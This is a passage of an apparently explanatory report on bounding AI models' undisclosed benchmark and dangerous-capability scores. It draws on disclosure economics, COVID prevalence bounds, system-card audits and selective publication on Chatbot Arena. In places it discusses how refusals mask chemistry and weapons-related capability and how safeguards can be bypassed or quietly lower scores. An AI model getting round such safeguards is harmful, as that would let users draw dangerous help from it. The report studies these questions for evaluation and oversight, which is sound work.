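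The strongest models are also harder to predict than the average one. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures how many independent things a group of benchmarks tests. If λ₁ to λₖ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of k benchmarks, the measure is:

effective dimension = k² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²)

The effective dimension of k benchmarks is 1 if they are perfectly correlated and k if they are uncorrelated. For 12 benchmarks, Wang found an effective dimension of 2.1 across 295 models and 4.8 among the better half of those models. A single general factor separates weak models from strong ones, but it explains less of the differences among strong models.

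Wang then randomly split the 12 benchmarks into six visible and six hidden ones, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the model that came first on the visible benchmarks did not come first on the hidden ones, and on average almost three of the top five models changed. The leading models had nearly equal scores, so small differences could reorder them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against inferring which model leads on an undisclosed benchmark than against predicting a model's score on it to within a few points.

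Predicting a missing result from other benchmarks usually assumes a version of missing at random, meaning that among models with the same published scores, those missing the result resemble those that reported it. Chen and colleagues instead allow publication to depend on the missing result in any way, provided that, among cases with the same true result, publication does not depend on the proxy used to predict it. They call a proxy that meets this condition a weak shadow variable.

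An invented case shows how this works. Benchmark A has missing scores and benchmark B has none. Among models with a published score on A, 90% of those that reached a threshold on A also did well on B, compared with 20% of those that fell short. Among models without a published score on A, 55% did well on B. Let b be the share of these unscored models that would reach the threshold on A. Under the condition, the 90% and 20% apply to them too, so:

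0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.55

This gives b = 0.5, where the worst-case bounds would have allowed anything from 0 to 1. If A has many possible scores and B only separates good models from bad ones, the same reasoning usually gives a range instead of a single value. Chen and colleagues experimented with real customer-service conversations, using a language model's reading of each conversation as the proxy for a missing rating. The proxy made the ranges about 89% narrower.

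The condition is easy to violate with a developer's benchmarks. If a company looks at its scores on both A and B and publishes only the more flattering one, then whether it publishes A depends on B. A proxy the company had not seen when it decided what to publish, such as an outsider's later test of the same model, would be more credible.

### Combining several bounds

When several ranges all hold for the same quantity, the true value must lie in their overlap. Manski gives an example with three clinicians, whose records separately place their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If patients of all three clinicians have the same chance of survival, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Econometricians call this an intersection bound. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, makes no difference here because the other two set both limits, so a range's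 position matters as well as its width.

The same is true of a withheld score. If scores never fall from one model to the next, the quarter 6 model scored between 0.45 and 0.62. Suppose an outside laboratory can establish only that it scored between 0.40 and 0.58. This range is slightly wider, but combining the two lowers the upper bound to 0.58, which fixes the crossing at quarter 7. A much narrower range of 0.54 to 0.64 would leave the crossing date as uncertain as before, because the upper bound would stay at 0.62.

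If the ranges do not overlap, at least one assumption behind them is false. That would happen if the laboratory placed the score between 0.65 and 0.80. The developer's model might have regressed in quarter 7, or the laboratory might have used a protocol that gave the model more help. Even if the ranges overlap, the assumptions may be wrong. For example, if the clinicians' patients differ in how ill they are, the range from 0.5 to 0.6 describes none of them reliably.

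### COVID-19 infections under selective testing

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a similar problem with real data. It bounds the share of people in Illinois, New York and Italy who had ever had the virus. Health authorities published how many people they had tested and how many tests were positive. By 6 April 2020, they had tested 0.5% of the population in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without assumptions about the people who weren't tested, the range for each infection rate is at least 98 percentage points wide.

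Authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been close to an infected person. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that the infection rate among untested people was no higher than among tested people, an assumption they call testing monotonicity. They also assumed that every positive result was correct. Tests missed some infections, so Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong.

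In Illinois, 19.5% of the people tested had a positive result. If 40% of the negative results were wrong, the infection rate among tested people was 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805, or 0.517. Under testing monotonicity, the rate among untested people can be no higher, so 0.517 is also the upper bound for the whole state. The lower bound is the rate if only 10% of negative results were wrong and nobody outside the tested group, which was 0.5% of the population, had been infected. That rate is 0.005 × (0.195 + 0.1 × 0.805), or about 0.001.

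| Place, 6 April 2020 | Share tested | Share of tests positive | Bounds on the infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.001 to 0.517 |
| New York | 0.017 | 0.408 | 0.008 to 0.645 |
| Italy | 0.012 | 0.184 | 0.003 to 0.510 |

These ranges are wide, but they were enough to correct the common mistake of treating the death rate among confirmed cases as the risk of dying from the disease. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died. Because more people were infected than were confirmed, Manski and Molinari could place the death rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%.

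They also tried adding an expert's judgement. Anthony Fauci, then the director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had guessed that between 25% and 50% of infected people had no symptoms, while stressing that he had no data. If he was right, the lower bounds rise slightly, to 0.002 in Illinois, 0.011 in New York and 0.004 in Italy, and the upper bounds do not change. More testing of the same kind did not narrow the bounds much either. Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) reports bounds for 24 April of 0.004 to 0.525 in Illinois, 0.017 to 0.618 in New York and 0.006 to 0.471 in Italy.

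Manski and Molinari also used a restriction they call temporal monotonicity. By definition, the share of people who have ever had the virus cannot fall, so the share on any date is at least the highest lower bound for an earlier date and at most the lowest upper bound for a later one. The frontier score cannot fall either, but in the eight-model example that alone does not narrow the bounds. The narrower ranges came from assuming that individual models do not regress, which is a claim about capability and could be false.

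The study also shows how an assumption can limit how far the upper bound falls, regardless of the data. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, points out that if up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper bound cannot fall below 0.4, even if every test in the country is negative. If one test in ten is positive, the assumption also implies that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. He instead assumed that the test detects 70% to 95% of infections, a range the medical literature supported at the time, and kept the assumption that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people. By his formula, the upper bound for Illinois on 6 April is then 0.195/0.7, or about 0.28, a little over half of Manski and Molinari's figure.

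Stoye's method can also express how strong the selection was. Let κ be the odds that an infected person gets a test divided by the odds for an uninfected person. If testing is unrelated to infection, κ = 1. If κ is at least 5, the upper bound for Illinois falls to about 0.07. The conclusion that fewer than half the people in Illinois had been infected has a breakdown point of about κ = 0.38, so it would fail only if infected people were much less likely to get a test. That is hard to believe, since authorities were looking for infected people. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* obtains much narrower intervals than Manski and Molinari by imposing more structure on how people came to be tested, but notes that bounds allowing for uncertainty about that structure would be wider.

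Better data gave a narrower range than any of these assumptions did. Menachemi, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2020), in *Population Point Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Based on a Statewide Random Sample*, tested randomly chosen residents of Indiana, next to Illinois, between 25 and 29 April. The corrected estimate, from an *Erratum* (2020), is that 2.79% had a current or previous infection (95% confidence interval 2.02% to 3.70%). That interval is less than 2 percentage points wide, compared with about 52 for Illinois in the same week.

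The COVID-19 bounds depend on knowing the direction of selection, which was clear from public testing criteria that favoured people more likely to be infected. The corresponding assumption for AI would be that withheld scores are no higher on average than published ones. In the eight-model example, this would lower the upper bound on the mean from 0.586 to 0.338. But no public rule determines which scores a developer publishes, so assuming a direction requires guessing the developer's motive.

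### What silence can reveal

The missing scores are low if a developer withholds results because they are unimpressive, and high if it withholds them because they are alarming. If the three withheld scores average no more than the published ones, the mean of all eight is between 0.211 and 0.338. If they average at least as much, it is between 0.338 and 0.586. The only value in both ranges is 0.338, which is the estimate if scores are assumed to be missing at random.

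The crossing date depends even more on which scores the developer withheld. It came in quarter 7 if the developer withheld scores only when a model failed to beat earlier ones, and in quarter 1 if it withheld only scores of 0.60 or higher.

Economists have worked out when buyers can infer a result from silence alone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it at no cost. A developer in the same position that wants to look capable will publish a perfect score. Buyers then know that a silent developer has a lower score, so a developer with the next best score gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers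 can treat silence as a score of 0.

The argument requires everyone to know that the developer has a score and whether it wants to look more or less capable. A developer that wants to look safe on a test of dangerous capabilities has the opposite incentive. Developers with the lowest scores disclose first, then those with the next lowest, until observers take silence to mean a score of 1. A company that wants customers to see a powerful product and regulators to see a harmless one has both incentives, so the argument does not determine which scores it would withhold.

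Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the requirement that everyone knows the information exists. If a silent developer may simply not have run the test, silence is less damaging, and developers with poor scores can hide among those with none. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the developer wants to look capable, and outsiders think there is a probability p that it has run the test. It publishes any score above a cutoff t and withholds the rest. At the cutoff, publishing must look exactly as good as silence, so t equals the average score that outsiders expect from a silent developer:

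t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p. The cutoff is about 0.24 if p is 0.9 and about 0.41 if p is 0.5. As p approaches 1, the cutoff falls to 0, as in the earlier result. Even if p is 0.9, a model with no disclosed score could still score above 0.24, because the developer may not have tested it. An untested model could have any score, so the worst-case bounds are still 0 and 1.

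Selection by a motivated party can help the reader. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) analyse a researcher who takes k measurements and reports only the n most favourable. If measurement errors are normally distributed and the reader knows k, the selected results lead to better decisions than n random ones, because the reader can raise the standard of proof to match. If the errors are exponentially distributed, the selected results lead to worse decisions. Uncertainty about k tends to harm the reader. Outsiders reading a developer's published scores usually don't know k or, for some tests, which results the developer considers favourable.

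Ignoring motives discards some real knowledge, but that knowledge is too uncertain to settle a crossing date. Companies advertise their successes, so it is reasonable to guess that a missing score on a programming benchmark featured in every product launch is probably disappointing. But one exception can change the crossing date. If the developer withheld two scores because they were unimpressive and a third because it was alarming, the third alone would move the crossing to the quarter of that score. For a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, it is unclear even whether a missing score is more likely to be high or low.

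An outsider who cannot rule out either motive has to allow for every value that is possible under at least one of them. For the mean, those values run from 0.211 to 0.586, which is exactly the range without any assumption about motive. Assigning probabilities to the motives would give a single estimate, but it would depend on those probabilities, and the published scores contain no evidence about them.

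Assuming no regression places the quarter 6 score between 0.45 and 0.62 whatever the developer's motive for withholding it, but the date of the crossing still depends on that motive. If the developer withheld the score because the model was no better than its predecessor, the score was 0.45 and the crossing came in quarter 7. If the developer withheld it because it had reached 0.60, the crossing came in quarter 6. A rule announced before the test, such as a promise to publish every score below 0.60, could establish which quarter it was, provided outsiders could verify that the developer had run the test and followed the rule.

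## What developers' reports disclose and leave out

Developers often disclose partial information about a model's score instead of the exact number. In a system card, a developer may report a score the model reached with its safeguards on, judge the model to be below a threshold, or say that it did better than its predecessor. Each statement rules out some scores, so an analyst can narrow the full range from 0 to 1 to a smaller set.

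### From a statement to a set of scores

In the eight-model example, the threshold is 0.60, the quarter 5 model scored 0.45, and the developer withheld the scores from quarters 1, 4 and 6. The table shows which scores and crossing dates would remain possible if the developer now disclosed something about the quarter 6 model, without any assumption about how capability changes over time.

| Disclosure about the quarter 6 model | Its possible scores | Possible crossing dates | What an outsider must trust |
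|---|---|---|---|
| An exact score of 0.53 | 0.53 | 1, 4 or 7 | The score is true and comes from the stated protocol |
| A score of 0.53 with safeguards on | 0.53 to 1 | 1, 4, 6 or 7 | Safeguards never raise a score |
| "Below the threshold" | 0 to just under 0.60 | 1, 4 or 7 | The developer's threshold is 0.60 on this test |
| "Higher than the previous model" | Above 0.45 | 1, 4, 6 or 7 | Both models took the same test under the same protocol |
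| A redacted score | 0 to 1 | 1, 4, 6 or 7 | The developer ran the test |
| No report | 0 to 1 | 1, 4, 6 or 7 | Nothing |
| No announcement that the model exists | 0 to 1, but outsiders cannot count the model | Any time up to quarter 7 | Nothing |

A report that a model scored "below the threshold" is as useful for dating the crossing as an exact score of 0.53. If the developer reported this for all three models, the crossing would have to come in quarter 7. The report is less useful for other purposes, such as bounding the mean, because it allows any score below 0.60.

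When a developer says only that a model scored "higher than the previous model", the statement raises the lower bound on the score but leaves the upper bound at 1, the maximum. An outsider who assumes no regression gets almost the same lower bound without the statement. Showing that a model has not reached a threshold requires an upper bound, which a comparison with a weaker model cannot provide.

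Redacting a score leaves outsiders with as many possible values as not reporting it, unless someone else confirms something about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It advises developers to show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and to include that party's statement in the published report. If the third party confirmed that the redacted score was below 0.60, outsiders could rule out scores of 0.60 or higher, but they would have to trust that the third party had seen the real result.

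All the disclosures in the table also depend on the developer's honesty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Even a true score may be the best of several the developer obtained privately.

### Scores with safeguards on

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, the score with safeguards on is a lower bound on what the model could do without them, for instance if a user bypassed them.

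Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, measured how much refusals can lower a model's score. They gave four models from 2024 a set of chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of them correctly. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. If refusals counted as failures, o1 would therefore score below 15% on the rewritten questions, despite having answered at least 70% of the originals correctly.

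According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI reported o1's results both with and without safeguards, while Google reported Gemini 1.5's only with them. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term. If those versions still refused some questions, their scores are also only lower bounds on capability.

Outsiders who test a model themselves can also underestimate its capabilities. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A tester who didn't know about the safeguard could mistake a lower bound on the model's capability for an exact score.

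### Thresholds without numbers

A report that a model is "below the threshold" gives outsiders an upper bound on its capabilities only if they know the threshold and the test it applies to. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. For example, Google DeepMind judged that its models had no dangerous cyber capabilities but did not give its thresholds.

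OpenAI said that its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. If OpenAI has a threshold on this test, it must be above 70%, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is 71% or 100%. If OpenAI said only that a later model was below the threshold, that model could have scored 70%, or possibly much more.

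A developer's statement that a model is below a danger threshold is harder to use when the threshold depends on several tests. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous only if it scores at least 0.60 on both test A and test B. A model below the threshold might have a perfect score on A and 0.30 on B, or the reverse. The statement rules out only the combinations in which both scores reach 0.60, so it gives no upper bound on either score alone. If reaching 0.60 on either test were enough for the developer to consider the model dangerous, the same statement would mean that both scores were below 0.60.

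Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4 does not make clear to outsiders how to combine the test results. Anthropic judged the model to be below the biological weapons thresholds of concern for AI Safety Level 3, which requires stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many individual tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined its judgment. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This puts an upper bound on Sonnet 4's capabilities, but Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so the bound does not rule them out in Sonnet 4.

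Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below a dangerous capability level to give early warning that a model is approaching it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one level of help with cyberattacks but did not reach the level itself. If Google DeepMind had published both thresholds as scores on a single test, outsiders would have a lower and an upper bound on the model's score. Without those numbers, they know only that the model falls somewhere between the two thresholds.

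Developers may also apply stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI treats GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its term for a level that calls for such safeguards, but this does not establish that the model reached the threshold. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability, as OpenAI said in 2026 about one model's cyber capability, is consistent with any score.

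### Claude Opus 4 on three cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later Opus 4 on three ranges. Sonnet 3.7 passed two. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic did not report how many Opus 4 passed, only that it showed "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

If Opus 4 passed every range that Sonnet 3.7 had passed, it passed two or three ranges. Stein-Perlman similarly concludes that its performance must have been high. But "performance" may refer to progress through a range, including in unfinished attempts, and "generally" may allow for exceptions. Opus 4 could then have made more progress on average while failing a range that Sonnet 3.7 had passed. On the loosest reading, Opus 4 could have passed anywhere from zero to three ranges, although zero would be a strange result to describe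 this way.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold were passing two ranges, Sonnet 3.7 would already have crossed it, and Opus 4's result could not change the crossing date. If it were passing all three, we could not tell under either reading whether Opus 4 had reached it. Anthropic did publish counts in the same report for a smaller set of four network challenges. Opus 4 solved two of them, and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none.

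### Audits that count missing results

Several groups have audited what developers disclose. Only the audit figures on missing results can be used directly as the missing share in the bounds, because the figures on missing methods describe how well developers documented results they did publish.

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations comes closest to a count of missing results. It covers one leading model from each of eight developers in 2025 and four areas of risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Of the 32 entries, 15 are "Not Mentioned".

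All 15 of these gaps come from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which mentioned evaluations in only 5 of their 20 combinations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentioned them in all 12 of theirs. If an analyst wanted to estimate the share of the 32 combinations in which the model would reach a danger threshold, the worst-case bounds would be at least 15/32, or 0.47, wide. Bounds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone could be much narrower, but they would describe only those companies' models.

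A report can also mention a test without giving a score, so 0.47 is a minimum. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help someone plan or carry out an attack with chemical or biological weapons, but it did not disclose the tests' scope or methods. Outsiders therefore know that Meta has results but have no score under a stated protocol.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) summarises the latest update of the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. Researchers tried to fill in 45 fields about each agent, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or 15%.

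The fields behind that 15% cover all kinds of information about an agent, so it is not the missing share for any particular score. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, so bounds on the share that would pass some internal safety test would be at least 0.83 wide. They disclosed no third-party testing results for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards. Many developers documented the underlying language model instead, but an agent's tools and memory can change what the model does, so the model's score doesn't replace a missing score for the agent.

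An overall transparency score is even less suitable as an estimate of the share of results that are missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Only a few indicators concern evaluations. One is whether the developer published risk evaluations when it released the model, which bears on missing results. Another is whether it published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations, which concerns methods.

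Wan and colleagues changed the indicators for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and made several of them harder to satisfy, so the fall of 17 points does not mean that companies withheld 17% more results. Of the companies they contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies. They found that companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but said too little about how they had run them.

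### Audits that look for missing methods

Under the STREAM standard, a report should state, among other things, which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies when they wrote the standard.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

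At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report came close to that on any single test:

- OpenAI's report on o3 satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.
- Anthropic's report on Opus 4 satisfied at most 11 of 23.
- Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied at most 5 of 19.

None of the companies included an example question, a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that last item, outsiders cannot turn "below the threshold" into a number. The three reviewers helped write the standard and acknowledge that some of their judgements were subjective, but others can easily check that these items are missing.

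Some omissions make a score harder to interpret without making it uncertain. On six tests, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, it was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison would not change Gemini's scores or the bounds on them, but it makes the results look more worrying.

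*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

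The collection also gives a rough idea of how few possible scores are public. It contains results for 49,865 of about 3.7 million possible pairs of a model and a benchmark, or 1.4%. Many of the other pairs would make no sense, such as a coding model on a medical benchmark, and some results may exist outside the collection. Still, an analyst who wanted to bound the average over every pair would be missing almost 99% of the scores, and so needs to choose a narrower group of models and tests first.

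Undisclosed test methods affect the bounds indirectly, because a score from an unknown protocol may differ from the score under the stated one. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. Stein-Perlman notes that the company later recalculated the score allowing the model several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72.

An analyst can allow for an undisclosed protocol by assuming a limit on how much it could change the score. Suppose the developer in the eight-model example publishes a score of 0.53 for quarter 6 but not the protocol. If the protocol could change the score by up to 0.05 in either direction, the score under the stated protocol lies between 0.48 and 0.58, so the model fell short of the threshold. If it could change the score by up to 0.10, the range is 0.43 to 0.63, and quarter 6 is again a possible crossing date. The breakdown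 point, the smallest limit at which a crossing in quarter 6 becomes possible, is 0.07.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the researchers' cutoff of 5%. By another of their counts, only 7.2% of the pairs with results from several parties exceeded the cutoff, so how often scores differ this much depends on how an analyst matches the results.

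Newer system cards have similar weaknesses. Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because doing so required internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and can raise its score without a matching rise in ability. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details it used to provide.

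### A virology test across six models

The Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well models solve problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. The model picks a single correct answer in one format and has to pick every correct answer in a harder format, which SecureBio recommends.

The table classifies what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about successive models, according to Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute. It also includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 for comparison. A published score is classified as a point. The intervals depend on the assumption that a model scores no higher in the harder format than in the easier one.

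| Model | Pick one correct answer | Pick every correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Point | Interval |
| OpenAI o3 | Point | Interval |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Point or interval | Point or interval |
| Claude Opus 4 | Interval | Point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Point or interval | Point or interval |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Point | Interval |
| Llama 4 | Missing | Missing |
| DeepSeek R1 | Missing | Missing |

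The institute lists a virology test with quantitative results for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't give the answer format, so one column should hold a point and the other an interval. An analyst who rejects the assumption about difficulty must mark every interval as "missing". No column then has a point for all six models from the three leading developers, although all three published virology results.

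OpenAI reported a score of 59% for both o1 and o3 in the easier format, which suggests no progress. Assuming a model scores no higher in the harder format than in the easier one, each model's score in the harder format lies between 0 and 59%, so the change from o1 to o3 could be anything from a fall of 59 points to a rise of 59. When SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, so that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

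The reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so even two results in the same column may not be strictly comparable. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon among the leaders in November 2026.

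### Models that outsiders cannot test or count

Some developers announce a model but restrict who can use it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Because OpenAI announced the model, outsiders can include it in their list of models and count its missing scores. The 81 flaws show considerable ability, but they are not a score on a benchmark that has been used to test other models.

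Outsiders know much less about models that a company keeps entirely to itself. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to the article, many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some people inside and outside the companies wanted future frontier models kept for internal use only.

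Mills attributes this account to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and names none of them. With that many sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the gap. But colleagues who discuss the same models are not independent witnesses, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Readers also cannot check which models each person had seen. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies describe their safety practices but give no scores. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

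The phrase "far more powerful" cannot be converted into scores because it comes without a benchmark, a protocol or a date. If the account is right, its main effect on the bounds is to rule out the assumption that these companies have no unannounced models. Any upper limit on the frontier score among all their models depends on that assumption.

The same article contains some evidence that depends less on unnamed sources. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check such proofs without trusting anyone at the companies. Correct proofs would establish a lower bound on what an unreleased model could do in mathematics by the date of publication, but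 would provide little evidence about its abilities in virology or hacking.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

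A summary of results need not include a score, so a developer may be able to comply with a statement such as "below the threshold". But the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders some reason to trust what a developer says. It also requires developers to describe redactions, which should make it easier to tell a redacted result from a test that the developer never ran.

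Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out from it anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore have a model's exact score when the public has only a range of possible scores or no information about the score.

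New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's rules on what large developers must publish and what they may redact.

Under all three sets of rules, developers must report on a particular model mainly when they release it. California also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but they do not have to publish these summaries. A company can therefore comply with the law without telling the public how many unreleased models it has.

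## Statistical studies of selection among scores

Some of the firmest conclusions so far depend on a single published score. In the eight-model example, the 0.62 from quarter 7 sets both the lower bound on the frontier score and the latest possible crossing date. Apart from ordinary sampling error, that score is a safe lower bound if the developer ran the test once and reported the result. It is less safe if the developer privately tested several model variants or runs, called hidden attempts, and published only the best score.

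### The best of 27 attempts

Suppose a model's true score is 0.60, meaning it would correctly answer 60% of an endless supply of similar questions. If each attempt uses 500 new questions, the result has a standard error of about 0.022. A single attempt gives 0.60 on average, but the highest of 27 independent, normally distributed results is on average 2.0 standard errors higher. A developer that published only the best of 27 attempts would therefore report about 0.644 on average.

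An ordinary significance test gives little protection against selection among scores. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a model passes as scoring above 0.60 if its measured score is at least 1.645 standard errors higher. A model with a true score of exactly 0.60 passes on 5% of attempts, but its probability of passing at least once in 27 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%.

The attempts are less independent if the developer uses the same 500 questions every time. An easy set of questions then helps every attempt equally, and only the randomness in the model's answers differs between runs. The best result is still too high on average, but by less than if each attempt used new questions.

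When the attempts come from different variants of a model, choosing the highest score may also select a variant that really is better. That part of the gain is real, but it can still mislead outsiders if the developer publishes one variant's score and releases another.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise results, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and choose which one to publish.

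The researchers collected a sample of votes between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues could not calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among its private variants, because they did not have the variants' final scores. Instead, they experimented with models from Cohere, which employed many of them and competes on the site. They submitted two copies of one model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margins of error, about 20 points for each score, but a company allowed to publish only the higher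 score would have gained four places by luck.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Some of that difference may reflect quality and some may be luck, but one pair of scores is not enough to tell how much is due to each.

The paper also simulates the gain from testing more variants, but it reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Testing more variants should not produce a smaller gain, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

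### The file drawer

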